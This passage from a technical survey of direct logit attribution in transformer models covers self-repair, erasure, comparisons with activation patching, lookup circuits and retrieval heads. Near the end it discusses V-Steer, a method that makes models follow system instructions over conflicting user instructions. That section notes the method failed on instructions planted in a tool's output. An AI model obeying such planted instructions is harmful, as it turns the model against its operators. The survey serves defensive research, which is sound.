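That study covers one head in a very small model, but erasure seems to be common in larger ones. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared layer updates on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers wrote in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about -0.2. If two such updates have the same length, the second removes a fifth of the first. Non-adjacent layers showed no opposition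 on average, and the GPT-2 and Phi families did not have the pattern.

To test whether the second layer responds to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's update up or down in the second layer's input. The second layer's correction grew almost linearly with the size of the update. They also estimated that the second layer cancelled some directions in the first layer's update almost completely and reinforced others by about half.

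For a particular answer, it matters whether the next layer cancels that answer's direction, and an average cosine doesn't measure this. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this idea. If it is right, large DLA terms in the first two thirds of a model, where the corrections are strongest, may often belong to candidates that the next layer removes.

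### Self-repair

Suppose one head adds 1 nat to A's margin and a second adds 0.1, but the second adds 0.8 when the first head's output is missing. Removing the first head then lowers the margin by 0.3, and removing the second lowers it by 0.1. Single ablations would make both heads look unimportant, even though removing both lowers the margin by 1.1, the sum of their DLA terms.

McGrath and colleagues called this kind of compensation the Hydra effect. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then recalculated every later layer's direct contribution to the model's original top token.

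In their examples, when they ablated an attention layer, a single later attention layer increased its contribution, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLPs, which had been lowering the top token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Attention accounted for much more of the compensation after ablations in early layers than in later ones. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs that had stopped erasing. At that layer, the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

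Erasure and self-repair can both make the total effect of an ablation zero. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model in which the output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is an early component's output and $f$ is the response of a later one. In erasure, $f = -x$, so $y$ is always zero and the early component's signal never reaches the output. In self-repair, $f$ is normally zero but supplies the missing value when $x$ is absent, so the signal always reaches the output.

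Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair is the sum over other components in the equation at the start of this section, with its sign reversed.

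"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found that when an attention head is removed, later layers partly make up for the loss. This self-repair occurred in models from several families, but the amount was noisy. For a single head in Pythia-410M, it varied widely from one token to the next. On some tokens the repair was larger than the loss, so the model gave the right token a higher logit without the head than with it. Because of this variation, no fixed correction would turn direct logit attribution (DLA) terms into total effects.

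The word "repair" may also suggest too much purpose. Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that name movers normally read, and the backup heads began copying names as well. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it may leave a signal that it is done. On this account, the backup heads copy names whenever that signal is absent, without detecting damage. Rushing and Nanda regard the idea as speculative and note that some common kinds of head don't seem to have backups.

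### Repair by the final normalisation

Part of the self-repair happens without any other component changing its output. Removing a head often shrinks the divisor of the final normalisation, which enlarges all the remaining terms. If those terms add up to 4 nats, a 5% smaller divisor raises their sum by 0.21 nats.

Rushing and Nanda studied head L11H2 in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. When they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, the normalisation's divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens. When they replaced it with zeros, the divisor shrank on all of them. Replacing the output of another head in the same layer with zeros sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though that head's direct effect was positive. Only the normalisation comes after these heads, so no other later component could have caused this.

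Across many layers, the change in the divisor made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, and the lower limit removes cases where the normalisation made the loss worse. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

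The figure is for the right token's logit relative to the vocabulary average, and this difference is often large. The effect on the margin between two close answers could be much smaller.

Anti-erasure in the last MLP accounts for more of the repair, and much of this effect often comes from a few neurons. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda removed a head just before the final MLP on tokens where its direct effect was highest. In over 40% of cases, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the loss. The neurons that respond vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

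### Comparing attribution with interventions

Newer studies have compared scores from an ordinary run with the effects of intervening on many components. Some find close agreement, but mostly for scores that account for a component's influence through later layers.

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) introduce a method called Unpack. One of its scores measures how strongly a component affects the attention weights of later heads, and another measures how strongly it affects the inputs of later neurons. To test these scores, Chen et al. subtracted a component's output from what all later attention layers read, or from what all later MLPs read. They then measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text.

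In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between score and damage among components in the same layer was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. One ordinary run therefore contains enough information to predict how much later components depend on an earlier one. The scores are not DLA terms and don't refer to any particular answer, so they don't show whether that dependence helps the right answer or a rival.

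Jantsch and colleagues also trace influence through later layers, but to a particular answer. Their scores had a modest rank correlation with patching across all heads, but among the heads with a real causal effect, the correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed.

Unpack also starts from DLA terms and passes credit back to earlier components. Chen and colleagues used it to look for constant contributions. They compared prompts from the name task with control prompts with three different names, so that no name was repeated. For each component, they measured how often it appeared among the sources feeding a known part of the circuit.

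Path patching had already confirmed some components. In layers 2 to 6, these appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts, while other components dropped by at most 19 points. Layer-0 components received high credit on both sets of prompts, as a constant bias would. A drop in credit when the task is removed therefore suggests that a component matters to the task. This is less clear in layers 7 and 8, where the confirmed components dropped by only about 15 points. The comparison also requires a suitable control prompt, which Chen and colleagues did not have for the greater-than task.

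*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* found a similar mismatch in Gemma-3-12B, where direct scores identified several layer-0 heads that causal patching did not. The two methods agreed more closely near the output. In both Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, most of the ten strongest heads by patching were in the upper layers.

A constant contribution is still part of the margin, as the model's bias constant is. It helps explain why A beat B by the amount it did, but it can't explain why the model chose A on one prompt and B on another, which is usually what experiments comparing two prompts are designed to find out.

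The largest disagreement between attribution and patching comes from *reward-lens*, which compared them in Skywork and ArmoRM, two reward models (models that score responses). It copied each attention or MLP layer's output from the run on a worse response into the run on a better response to the same prompt. It ranked all 64 components by the size of the resulting change and by the size of their direct contributions. The mean correlation between the two rankings was -0.256 for Skywork and -0.027 for ArmoRM.

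The next table shows the top three components on each measure for Skywork's helpfulness example, in units of the model's score.

| Rank | Largest direct contribution | Largest patching effect |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | MLP 31: 5.60 | MLP 0: 30.31 |
| 2 | MLP 30: 1.90 | MLP 1: 11.53 |
| 3 | MLP 29: 0.91 | Attention 0: 6.09 |

The early layers had large patching effects because the experiment swapped their outputs at every position in the text, and everything later in the model builds on those outputs. The late MLPs had almost no patching effect, which is harder to explain. The paper suggests that parallel routes compensated for them. This can't explain the result for MLP 31, because only the final normalisation comes after it.

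If the 5.60 refers to the better response alone, MLP 31 may contribute about as much to the worse one, so swapping the outputs would change little. If the 5.60 is already the difference between the two responses, the swap at the last token should have changed the score by a similar amount, and the result needs another explanation.

The evidence is also limited to six correlations, three per model, each computed from a single pair of responses. They range from -0.445 to +0.125. This is enough to conclude that a ranking by direct contribution can differ greatly from a ranking by total effect, but not to estimate how often that happens.

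### When the intervention misleads

Researchers often judge DLA against ablation, but ablation can put a model into an internal state that no real text would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that training never prepared the model for such states, so some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment. They suggest not replacing activations with zeros, holding the normalisation scale fixed, or using path patching to limit what changes.

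The type of intervention can also change the conclusion. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by the dot product of their outputs with the answer direction, then tests the selected heads by intervening on them all at once. The paper explicitly does not assume that the scores add up to the effect of the intervention. It also notes that replacing heads' outputs with their average from the opposite kind of prompt can change the response even when removing the heads does not. Suppose two heads each provide evidence for answer A. If one is removed, the other may be enough to keep A ahead. If the first head's output is instead replaced with one that supports B, the model receives contradictory evidence.

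In some experiments, patching changes the problem the researcher wants to study. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives models prompts with conflicting examples and looks for heads involved in resolving the conflict. Some earlier heads only encode the conflict. Replacing their outputs with those from a consistent prompt leaves nothing to resolve. The answer then changes, which makes it look as if these heads resolve the conflict.

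The paper therefore uses direct attribution to find the later heads, because it measures what each head writes in response to the evidence it actually received. Whether the earlier heads count as false positives depends on the question, since they helped cause the conflict but did not resolve it. Connecting the two groups still required an intervention. When the researchers ablated the most important of the earlier heads, the later heads became significantly less susceptible to the conflicting examples.

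## Studies that test attribution by intervening on the model

Few studies split a margin by layer and then intervene on the same layers with the same prompts. Gao and Gao did both in their work on in-context learning with arbitrary labels. Their results show how far the two measurements can differ on a task whose computation they had traced in detail.

### How a model looks up a label

A typical prompt in their main experiments has twelve lines such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar", six for each label, followed by a new sentence and an arrow. In Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 36 layers counted from zero, Gao and Gao describe the computation as a lookup:

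1. In layers 10 to 23, about twenty "writer" heads copy the class of each example sentence (pleasant or unpleasant, say) into the residual stream at the label that follows it.
2. At the final arrow, two heads in layers 22 and 23 write the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers attend from the arrow to labels with a matching class, and copy those labels to the arrow.
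4. "Copier" heads in the last six layers turn the collected labels into logits.
5. About two dozen "brake" heads write against whichever label came most recently.

The evidence for the stored classes comes from patching attention keys and values separately. How much a head attends to an earlier position depends on that position's "key" vector, and the head copies the "value" vectors of the positions it attends to. Gao and Gao exchanged the two labels throughout a prompt and patched eight heads that read strongly from the label positions. Patching the values these heads took from those positions moved the margin by -2.16 nats, while patching the keys moved it by +0.56 nats. When they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class, patching the same heads' keys moved the margin by -0.55 nats, and patching their values moved it by only +0.10 nats. The values therefore carry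 the label's identity and the keys the class of its sentence.

The lookup also depends on whether any label has appeared twice, which early heads detect. If none has, the reader heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and retrieve little. Adding the direction that signals a repeat reduced one strong reader head's attention on the first token from 0.91 to 0.37, even though no label in the prompt repeated.

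### Direct contributions against patching

On the twelve-example prompts, the right label led by 0.68 nats on average. Gao and Gao used DLA to split this margin into terms, whose sum matched the model's margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats. They then replaced the new sentence with one of the other class, which lowered the margin by 1.33 nats, and split that change the same way. The last row below shows what remains after subtracting the reported terms.

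| Part of the model | Contribution to the margin | Contribution to the change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attention, layers 21 to 29 | +0.14 | -0.36 |
| Attention, layers 30 to 35 | +0.66 | -1.12 |
| Late MLPs | -0.11 | +0.25 |
| Everything else | -0.01 | -0.10 |
| Total | +0.68 | -1.33 |

When Gao and Gao replaced only the attention outputs of layers 21 to 29 at the arrow with those from the run with the other sentence, the margin moved by -1.10 nats. These layers, which contain the readers, carry 83% of the change but write only 27% of it directly to the logits, and the rest of their effect passes through later layers. The account above instead attributes nearly the whole answer to the last six layers of attention.

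The two heads that write the class of the new sentence are a more extreme case. Patching them moved the margin by -0.53 nats, or 40% of the change, while patching random pairs from the same layers moved it by less than 0.05. When Gao and Gao repeated the patch with the queries of later attention heads and the outputs of the late MLPs held fixed, the effect shrank to -0.01 nats. These heads have almost no direct effect, so a ranking by DLA would miss them even though they supply much of the information that decides the answer.

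A second experiment traced the routes from the readers to the logits. On different prompts, each with six examples, the researchers replaced the outputs of twenty readers with their outputs on class-flipped versions of the prompts. This accounted for -1.08 of a -1.80 nat change when the labels were rare words and -0.54 of -0.95 when they were symbols such as "foo", both close to 60%. The researchers then fixed the inputs of the late attention heads at their normal values, and then those of the late MLPs as well.

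| Route from the twenty readers | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Through late attention heads | -0.27 | -0.19 |
| Through late MLPs | -0.42 | -0.16 |
| Straight to the logits | -0.39 | -0.19 |
| Total | -1.08 | -0.54 |

The direct path accounts for a little over a third of the readers' effect. This is close to the first experiment, where the direct terms for layers 21 to 29 were 33% of the patching effect. The match may be partly luck, because the prompts and the sets of heads differ, but we would expect it if DLA measures the direct path correctly and leaves out the others.

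The results for the late MLPs are harder to reconcile. In the first experiment, their direct terms opposed the change by 0.25 nats, but in the second, the MLPs passed on a sizeable part of it. Both results could be right, because an MLP responds to everything in the stream, not just the readers. Gao and Gao don't explain the difference.

The routes also vary between models. In SmolLM3-3B, twenty readers accounted for the entire change, and 37% of their effect on rare-word labels reached the logits directly. In Llama-3.2-3B, twenty readers accounted for about half of the change, and fixing the inputs of the late layers did not reduce the readers' effect. Direct logit attribution (DLA) should therefore come closer to the readers' total effect in Llama than in the other two models.

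### When many heads each do a little

No head in Qwen3-4B directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the margin. A head's contribution can therefore change by at most 0.4 nats, from +0.2 to -0.2, so a change of 1.33 nats needs at least four heads. In practice, 14 heads accounted for half of the change and 46 for 80%. In SmolLM3, 8 heads accounted for half and 45 for 80%.

From this arithmetic, Gao and Gao predicted that removing the seven copier heads whose direct terms changed most would lower the 0.68-nat margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. Throughout the study, they removed a head by replacing its output with its average over the prompts. The margin fell by 0.16 nats, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. Gao and Gao count this as weak support, but the interval contains both zero and the whole predicted range, so the experiment doesn't distinguish the predicted effect from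 no effect.

Larger groups of heads gave clearer results. Gao and Gao chose each group using one set of prompts and tested it on different prompts, with random heads from the same layers as a control.

| Heads removed together | Largest effect of any single head | Effect of the group | Effect of random heads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 readers, Qwen | -0.09 | -0.74 | +0.02 |
| 24 brakes, Qwen | +0.13 | +1.39 | +0.22 |
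| 20 readers, Llama | -0.09 | -0.56 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes, Llama | +0.12 | +1.90 | +0.12 |

Removing the "brakes" in Qwen, the components that reduce the margin, roughly triples it. In Llama, removing one head at a time would hardly have revealed the brakes, since 271 of the 288 heads tested each changed the margin by no more than 0.03 nats.

Like the copy suppression head in GPT-2, the brakes lower the right answer's score on average but serve a purpose. The readers attend more to recent labels, and without the brakes the model is biased toward whichever label came last. Gao and Gao expected training on prompts with many examples, where this bias lowers accuracy, to strengthen the brakes, but it did not. After 400 training steps, removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 after training on prompts with few examples.

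Limited output per head explains why one reader is not enough, but it doesn't fully explain why there are so many. If the readers were interchangeable, strengthening a few should make up for removing the others. Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 readers, which raised the loss by 0.89 nats with rare-word labels. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced that increase only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight gave a worse result. The removed heads must have carried information that the other three lacked.

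### Keeping only the named heads

A stricter test keeps the heads an analysis identified and replaces all the others. Gao and Gao did this only at the final arrow, so their test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stored them.

The result depended heavily on the replacement values. With averages from ordinary text, keeping the 67 named heads gave a margin of -0.79 nats for rare-word labels, down from +1.13. Keeping a random set gave -0.83, and keeping no heads gave -0.82. The replacements had pushed the stream so far from its normal state that the test no longer separated good sets from bad ones.

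Gao and Gao then used outputs from other prompts with the same pair of labels, and added 12 heads found in a further search. The named heads now kept about 0.67 of 1.14 nats for rare-word labels and 0.27 of 0.55 for symbols. Random sets of about the same size left 0.16 nats for rare-word labels and -0.10 for symbols.

An earlier version of this test had a mistake that made the circuit look much better. The replacement often came from a prompt with the same sentences but a different pair of labels. That prompt had the same correct pattern, so the replacement leaked the answer back into the model. On symbol labels, the 79 heads appeared to beat the full model by 0.49 nats with the leak, but fell 0.28 nats short without it.

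A later set of 189 heads produced a larger margin than the full model, by 0.89 nats on symbols and 1.26 on rare words. On balance, the remaining late heads reduce the margin, so replacing them raises it. A margin above 100% of the original can therefore result from lost suppression, and doesn't prove that the set reproduces the original computation.

### Examples against word meanings

Labels such as "animal" and "food" have meanings of their own. Gao and Gao wrote each prompt twice, once with the natural labels and once with the two words exchanged, so that sentences about animals carried the label "food". If $R$ is the part of the margin that follows the examples and $P$ the part that follows the words' meanings, then

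$$M_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{exchanged}} = R - P$$

In Qwen3-4B the two margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats. These give an $R$ of about 2.9 and a $P$ of about 2.5, so the examples had only slightly more influence than the meanings.

They measured the same quantities in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the margin with exchanged labels rose from -0.03 to +1.05 nats, and the summed single-head effects of all heads that held $P$ down rose from 1.73 to 4.03 nats. Larger models may follow exchanged labels partly because they suppress the words' usual meanings more strongly. However, $R$ also grew faster than $P$, the sample was only four models from one family, and a sum of single-head effects is weak evidence of what the heads do together.

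### Forbidden words

*Semantic Gravity Wells* combines DLA with patching to study why models use a word they have been told not to use. It tests Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, on 2,500 prompts that call for a one-word answer, with or without an instruction not to use a particular word, such as "Paris". With the instruction, the model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8.

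In this last group, without the instruction, the forbidden word's first token had an average probability of 0.94 on prompts where the model later disobeyed and 0.93 where it obeyed. With the instruction, the averages were 0.86 and 0.22. The next table shows the last layer's contribution to that token's logit when the instruction was present.

| Outcome | Attention | MLP | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
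| Model obeyed (465 prompts) | -1.18 | +9.66 | +8.48 |
| Model used the forbidden word (438 prompts) | -0.78 | +12.43 | +11.65 |

When the model disobeyed, attention suppressed the word slightly less and the MLP boosted it much more. The MLP accounted for 2.77 of the 3.17-logit difference. Without the instruction, the contributions were nearly the same in both groups.

These are contributions to a single token's logit, with no comparison to a competing answer, so the larger MLP term on failures could partly reflect a rise in the logits of all plausible answers. Measuring contributions to the margin between that token's logit and the best permitted word's would show whether it does.

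The patching experiment used 250 prompts, half of them failures. At the position where the answer begins, it replaced the residual stream after one layer with the stream from the run without the instruction, and measured the change in the forbidden word's probability.

| Layers patched | Change when the model had obeyed | Change when it had used the word |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 to 17 | less than 0.01 either way | less than 0.01 either way |
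| 20 to 23 | +0.01 to +0.06 | -0.05 to -0.14 |
| 24 and 25 | +0.02 to +0.07 | -0.14 to -0.15 |
| 26 and 27 | +0.24 to +0.38 | -0.11 to -0.14 |

The paper takes this as causal evidence that late layers carry the instruction's effect. The evidence from layer 27, the last layer, is weaker than it looks, because replacing the stream after that layer replaces the model's prediction with the prediction from the other run. The +0.38 is therefore the average difference between the two conditions, and the experiment would have returned it whatever the layers did.

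The negative average for failures, which suggests that the instruction made the forbidden word more likely, doesn't describe a typical failure. In the full data, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. The patched prompts came in equal numbers from five ranges of initial probability, but 70% of all failures are in the top range. In that range, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.19 on average even when the model disobeyed.

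Patching a single layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10. The study never patched MLP outputs on their own, although DLA had indicated that the MLPs had the larger influence. Patching the layer 27 MLP would add little, because only the final normalisation comes after it, so its direct effect is its whole effect. Patching the earlier MLPs would show whether later layers use or cancel their outputs.

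The current version of the paper corrects several errors in the first one, and all its experiments are new runs:

- The measure of the word's initial probability counted overlapping spellings more than once, and a cap at 1 hid the excess.
- The logit lens applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer.
- Each patching run reused a stored state that earlier patches had already altered.
- The confidence intervals treated repeated samples from one prompt as independent.
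- The prompts lacked the model's chat format, and the batches had padding on the wrong side.
- The code never applied a filter on initial probability that the paper described.
- The classification of failures did not check how often the same signs appeared in successes.

The last of these changed a conclusion. The model attends more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this attention pattern does not explain the failures. The new version also checks that the DLA terms add up to the logit and that an empty patch leaves the output unchanged. The second check would have caught the reused state, which no check on the DLA terms could reveal.

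### Promoting one answer or suppressing the other

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used patching to measure how much each layer promotes one answer and suppresses the other. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 160 pairs of prompts asking whether a goal was short-term or long-term. One prompt in each pair described a short-term goal, such as cooking dinner for the family, and the other described a long-term one, such as becoming a top chef. For each layer, they took the attention output at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into the model's run on the other prompt.

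Four attention layers (21, 24, 26 and 30) had the largest effects. At these layers, patching raised the log-probability of the donor prompt's answer much more than it lowered the competing answer's, by a factor of at least four in seven of the eight combinations of layer and direction. Patching showed that most MLPs also promoted more than they suppressed, although Rios-Sialer and colleagues had expected the MLPs to do the suppressing. The researchers concluded that suppression builds up from many small contributions.

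The softmax could produce such ratios by itself. Suppose that two answers, A and B, share all the probability, and let $m$ be the margin of A over B. Then

$$\frac{d \ln p_A}{dm} = p_B, \qquad \frac{d \ln p_B}{dm} = -p_A$$

For a small change in the margin, the ratio of promotion to suppression is therefore $p_B / p_A$, the odds against A before the patch. If B starts with 80% of the probability, the ratio is four whether the layer raised A's logit or lowered B's. A patch that makes a larger change, moving the margin from -4 to -2 nats, raises A's log-probability by 1.89 and lowers B's by only 0.11, a ratio of 17.

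Every patch in this experiment starts from a run that favours the competing answer, so we should expect high ratios. The same effect would explain why suppression seemed to come later. Patching the whole residual stream restored half of the right answer's log-probability by layer 22 in both directions, but the competing answer didn't lose half of its own until layer 25 or 27. Raw logits, measured against the vocabulary average, would separate the two effects better. The experiment still shows which layers move the margin, because that result doesn't depend on how the change divides between the answers.

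### Using attribution to choose heads

If DLA identifies heads that matter for a behaviour, removing them should damage that behaviour. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* tests this on questions about a fact hidden in a long text, where the model can't find the answer by matching words. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives near a certain landmark, and the question might ask who has been to the city where that landmark is.

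The method, LOCOS, calculates how much each head adds to the answer's logit from each position in the text, leaving out the final normalisation. If $\phi_j$ is the contribution from position $j$, and the fact takes up $n$ of the $N$ tokens, the head's score is

$$\sum_{j \in \text{fact}} \phi_j - \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{fact}} \phi_j$$

averaged over the tokens of many correct answers. The second term removes contributions that a head makes wherever it looks.

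The experimenters removed the top heads by substituting an average for the vectors that determine which tokens each head attends to. They then scored the answers to 800 new questions from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched the correct answers. The next table shows the scores for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.401 with all its heads.

| How the heads were chosen | Score after removing 50 heads |
|---|---:|
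| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Same comparison, using attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Earlier method that looks for literal copying | 0.292 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402 for every number of heads tested. The attention-only comparison is the most useful control because it differs from LOCOS only in ignoring what the heads write. Across six models, removing the heads chosen by LOCOS did more damage than removing those chosen by this control in three and about the same in two. In Gemma-3-27B the control did more damage, with a score of 0.118 after 20 removals compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Including what a head writes often helps, but where it attends is also informative on its own.

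LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so removing them will lower that logit even if they have no special role in retrieval. To address this, the paper also removes the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which it describes as heads that support the answer from elsewhere in the text. Removing those heads did no damage.

The control may not test what it is meant to, because many of the lowest-ranked heads probably suppress the answer, and removing such heads should not harm retrieval anyway. For a 20-token fact in a 2,000-token text, the score's second term is multiplied by about 0.01. A head that adds nothing from the fact would therefore have to add 99 logits from the rest of the text to score -1. A head that reads the fact and lowers the answer's logit by 1 also scores -1.

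Better evidence comes from tasks the experimenters did not use to choose the heads. In Qwen3-8B, removing the top 50 heads lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking objects through a story. Accuracy on arithmetic and on questions about well-known facts stayed near normal. Across six models and the two long-text tests, removing LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of twelve cases, so their advantage doesn't hold for every model and task.

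The paper's single-head patching measured the right answer's margin over its strongest competitor. Only two of the ten heads it ranked highest in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten for LOCOS. As with the readers and brakes, a group of heads can be essential even if testing them individually gives a different ranking.

### Using attribution to change an answer

Removing heads shows that a model needs them, but improving the model's answers is more useful in practice. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies DLA to cases where a user's message contradicts the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is supposed to take priority. For example, the system prompt might ask for an answer in English while the user asks for one in French.

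Their method, V-Steer, works as follows:

1. Run the model once on the prompt and note the most probable first token of the answer.
2. For each attention head, calculate how much the system instruction and the user's instruction each contribute directly to that token's logit.
3. Select the heads where the user's instruction contributes more.
4. In those heads, multiply the stored value vectors for the system instruction by 3.5 and those for the user's instruction by 0.25.
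5. Generate the answer as usual.

In the models tested, several heads share one set of value vectors, so if any head in a group meets the condition, the change affects the whole group.

On the Control Illusion benchmark, which consists of such conflicts, the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in 7% to 11% of cases. Zeng and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which heads to change. Each range covers four versions of the benchmark, and "collapsed" means the model kept repeating the same phrase.

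| Heads changed | Followed the system instruction | Answers that collapsed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chosen by DLA | 79% to 86% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 81% to 86% | 0.29% |
| Random half | 59% to 69% | 0.35% |
| Only heads that DLA did not choose | 5% to 16% | 0.38% |
| Chosen with gradients | 79% to 86% | 0.02% |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence for the attribution. Changing all the heads that DLA left out had little effect, so DLA had found nearly all the heads that mattered. The gradient method, which also takes later layers into account, did about equally well. Indirect effects seem to matter less for selecting heads than in the lookup circuit, perhaps because the method only has to sort heads into two groups, not measure each one accurately.

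Changing all heads worked slightly better than changing only the selected ones in every version of the benchmark (second row), which limits the practical value of the selection. Selecting heads with DLA reduces collapsed answers, but these were rare anyway. Most of the improvement comes from changing the relative weight of the two instructions.

A simpler version of V-Steer, which treats the whole system and user messages as the two instructions, lowered Llama's score on the knowledge test MMLU from 66.1 to 57.6. Reducing the user's message less, by multiplying by 0.75 instead of 0.25, lowered MMLU only to 64.2, and the model still followed the system instruction in 61% of cases on one version of Control Illusion. On IHEval, a broader set of conflicts, V-Steer raised the average score from 11.4 to 38.3, but the score stayed at zero for conflicts with instructions planted in a tool's output.

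The layer where a preference can be read most accurately can differ from the layer where it is easiest to change. In the study of short-term and long-term goals, Rios-Sialer and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to read a preference for near or distant outcomes. Accuracy peaked at 99.2% at layer 26. But adding a vector for this preference to the stream worked best at layer 22, where it multiplied the odds of a long-term completion by about 3.4. The effect dropped sharply from layer 23 onwards. By layer 26, most of the layers that could act on the change have already run.

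Gao and Gao repaired one failure by supplying the information a computation lacked. Qwen3-4B could not learn to label sentences by certain rules, such as whether a word had an odd or even number of letters, however many examples it was given. A linear classifier could not find the class in the stream, so the readers had nothing to match. When Gao and Gao wrote a class direction by hand into the stream at both the example labels and the new sentence, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Writing it in only one of the two places had almost no effect. The repair can't correct the model's errors on new questions, because the experimenter must already know the right class, but it confirms that the later parts of the lookup work once they receive the missing information.
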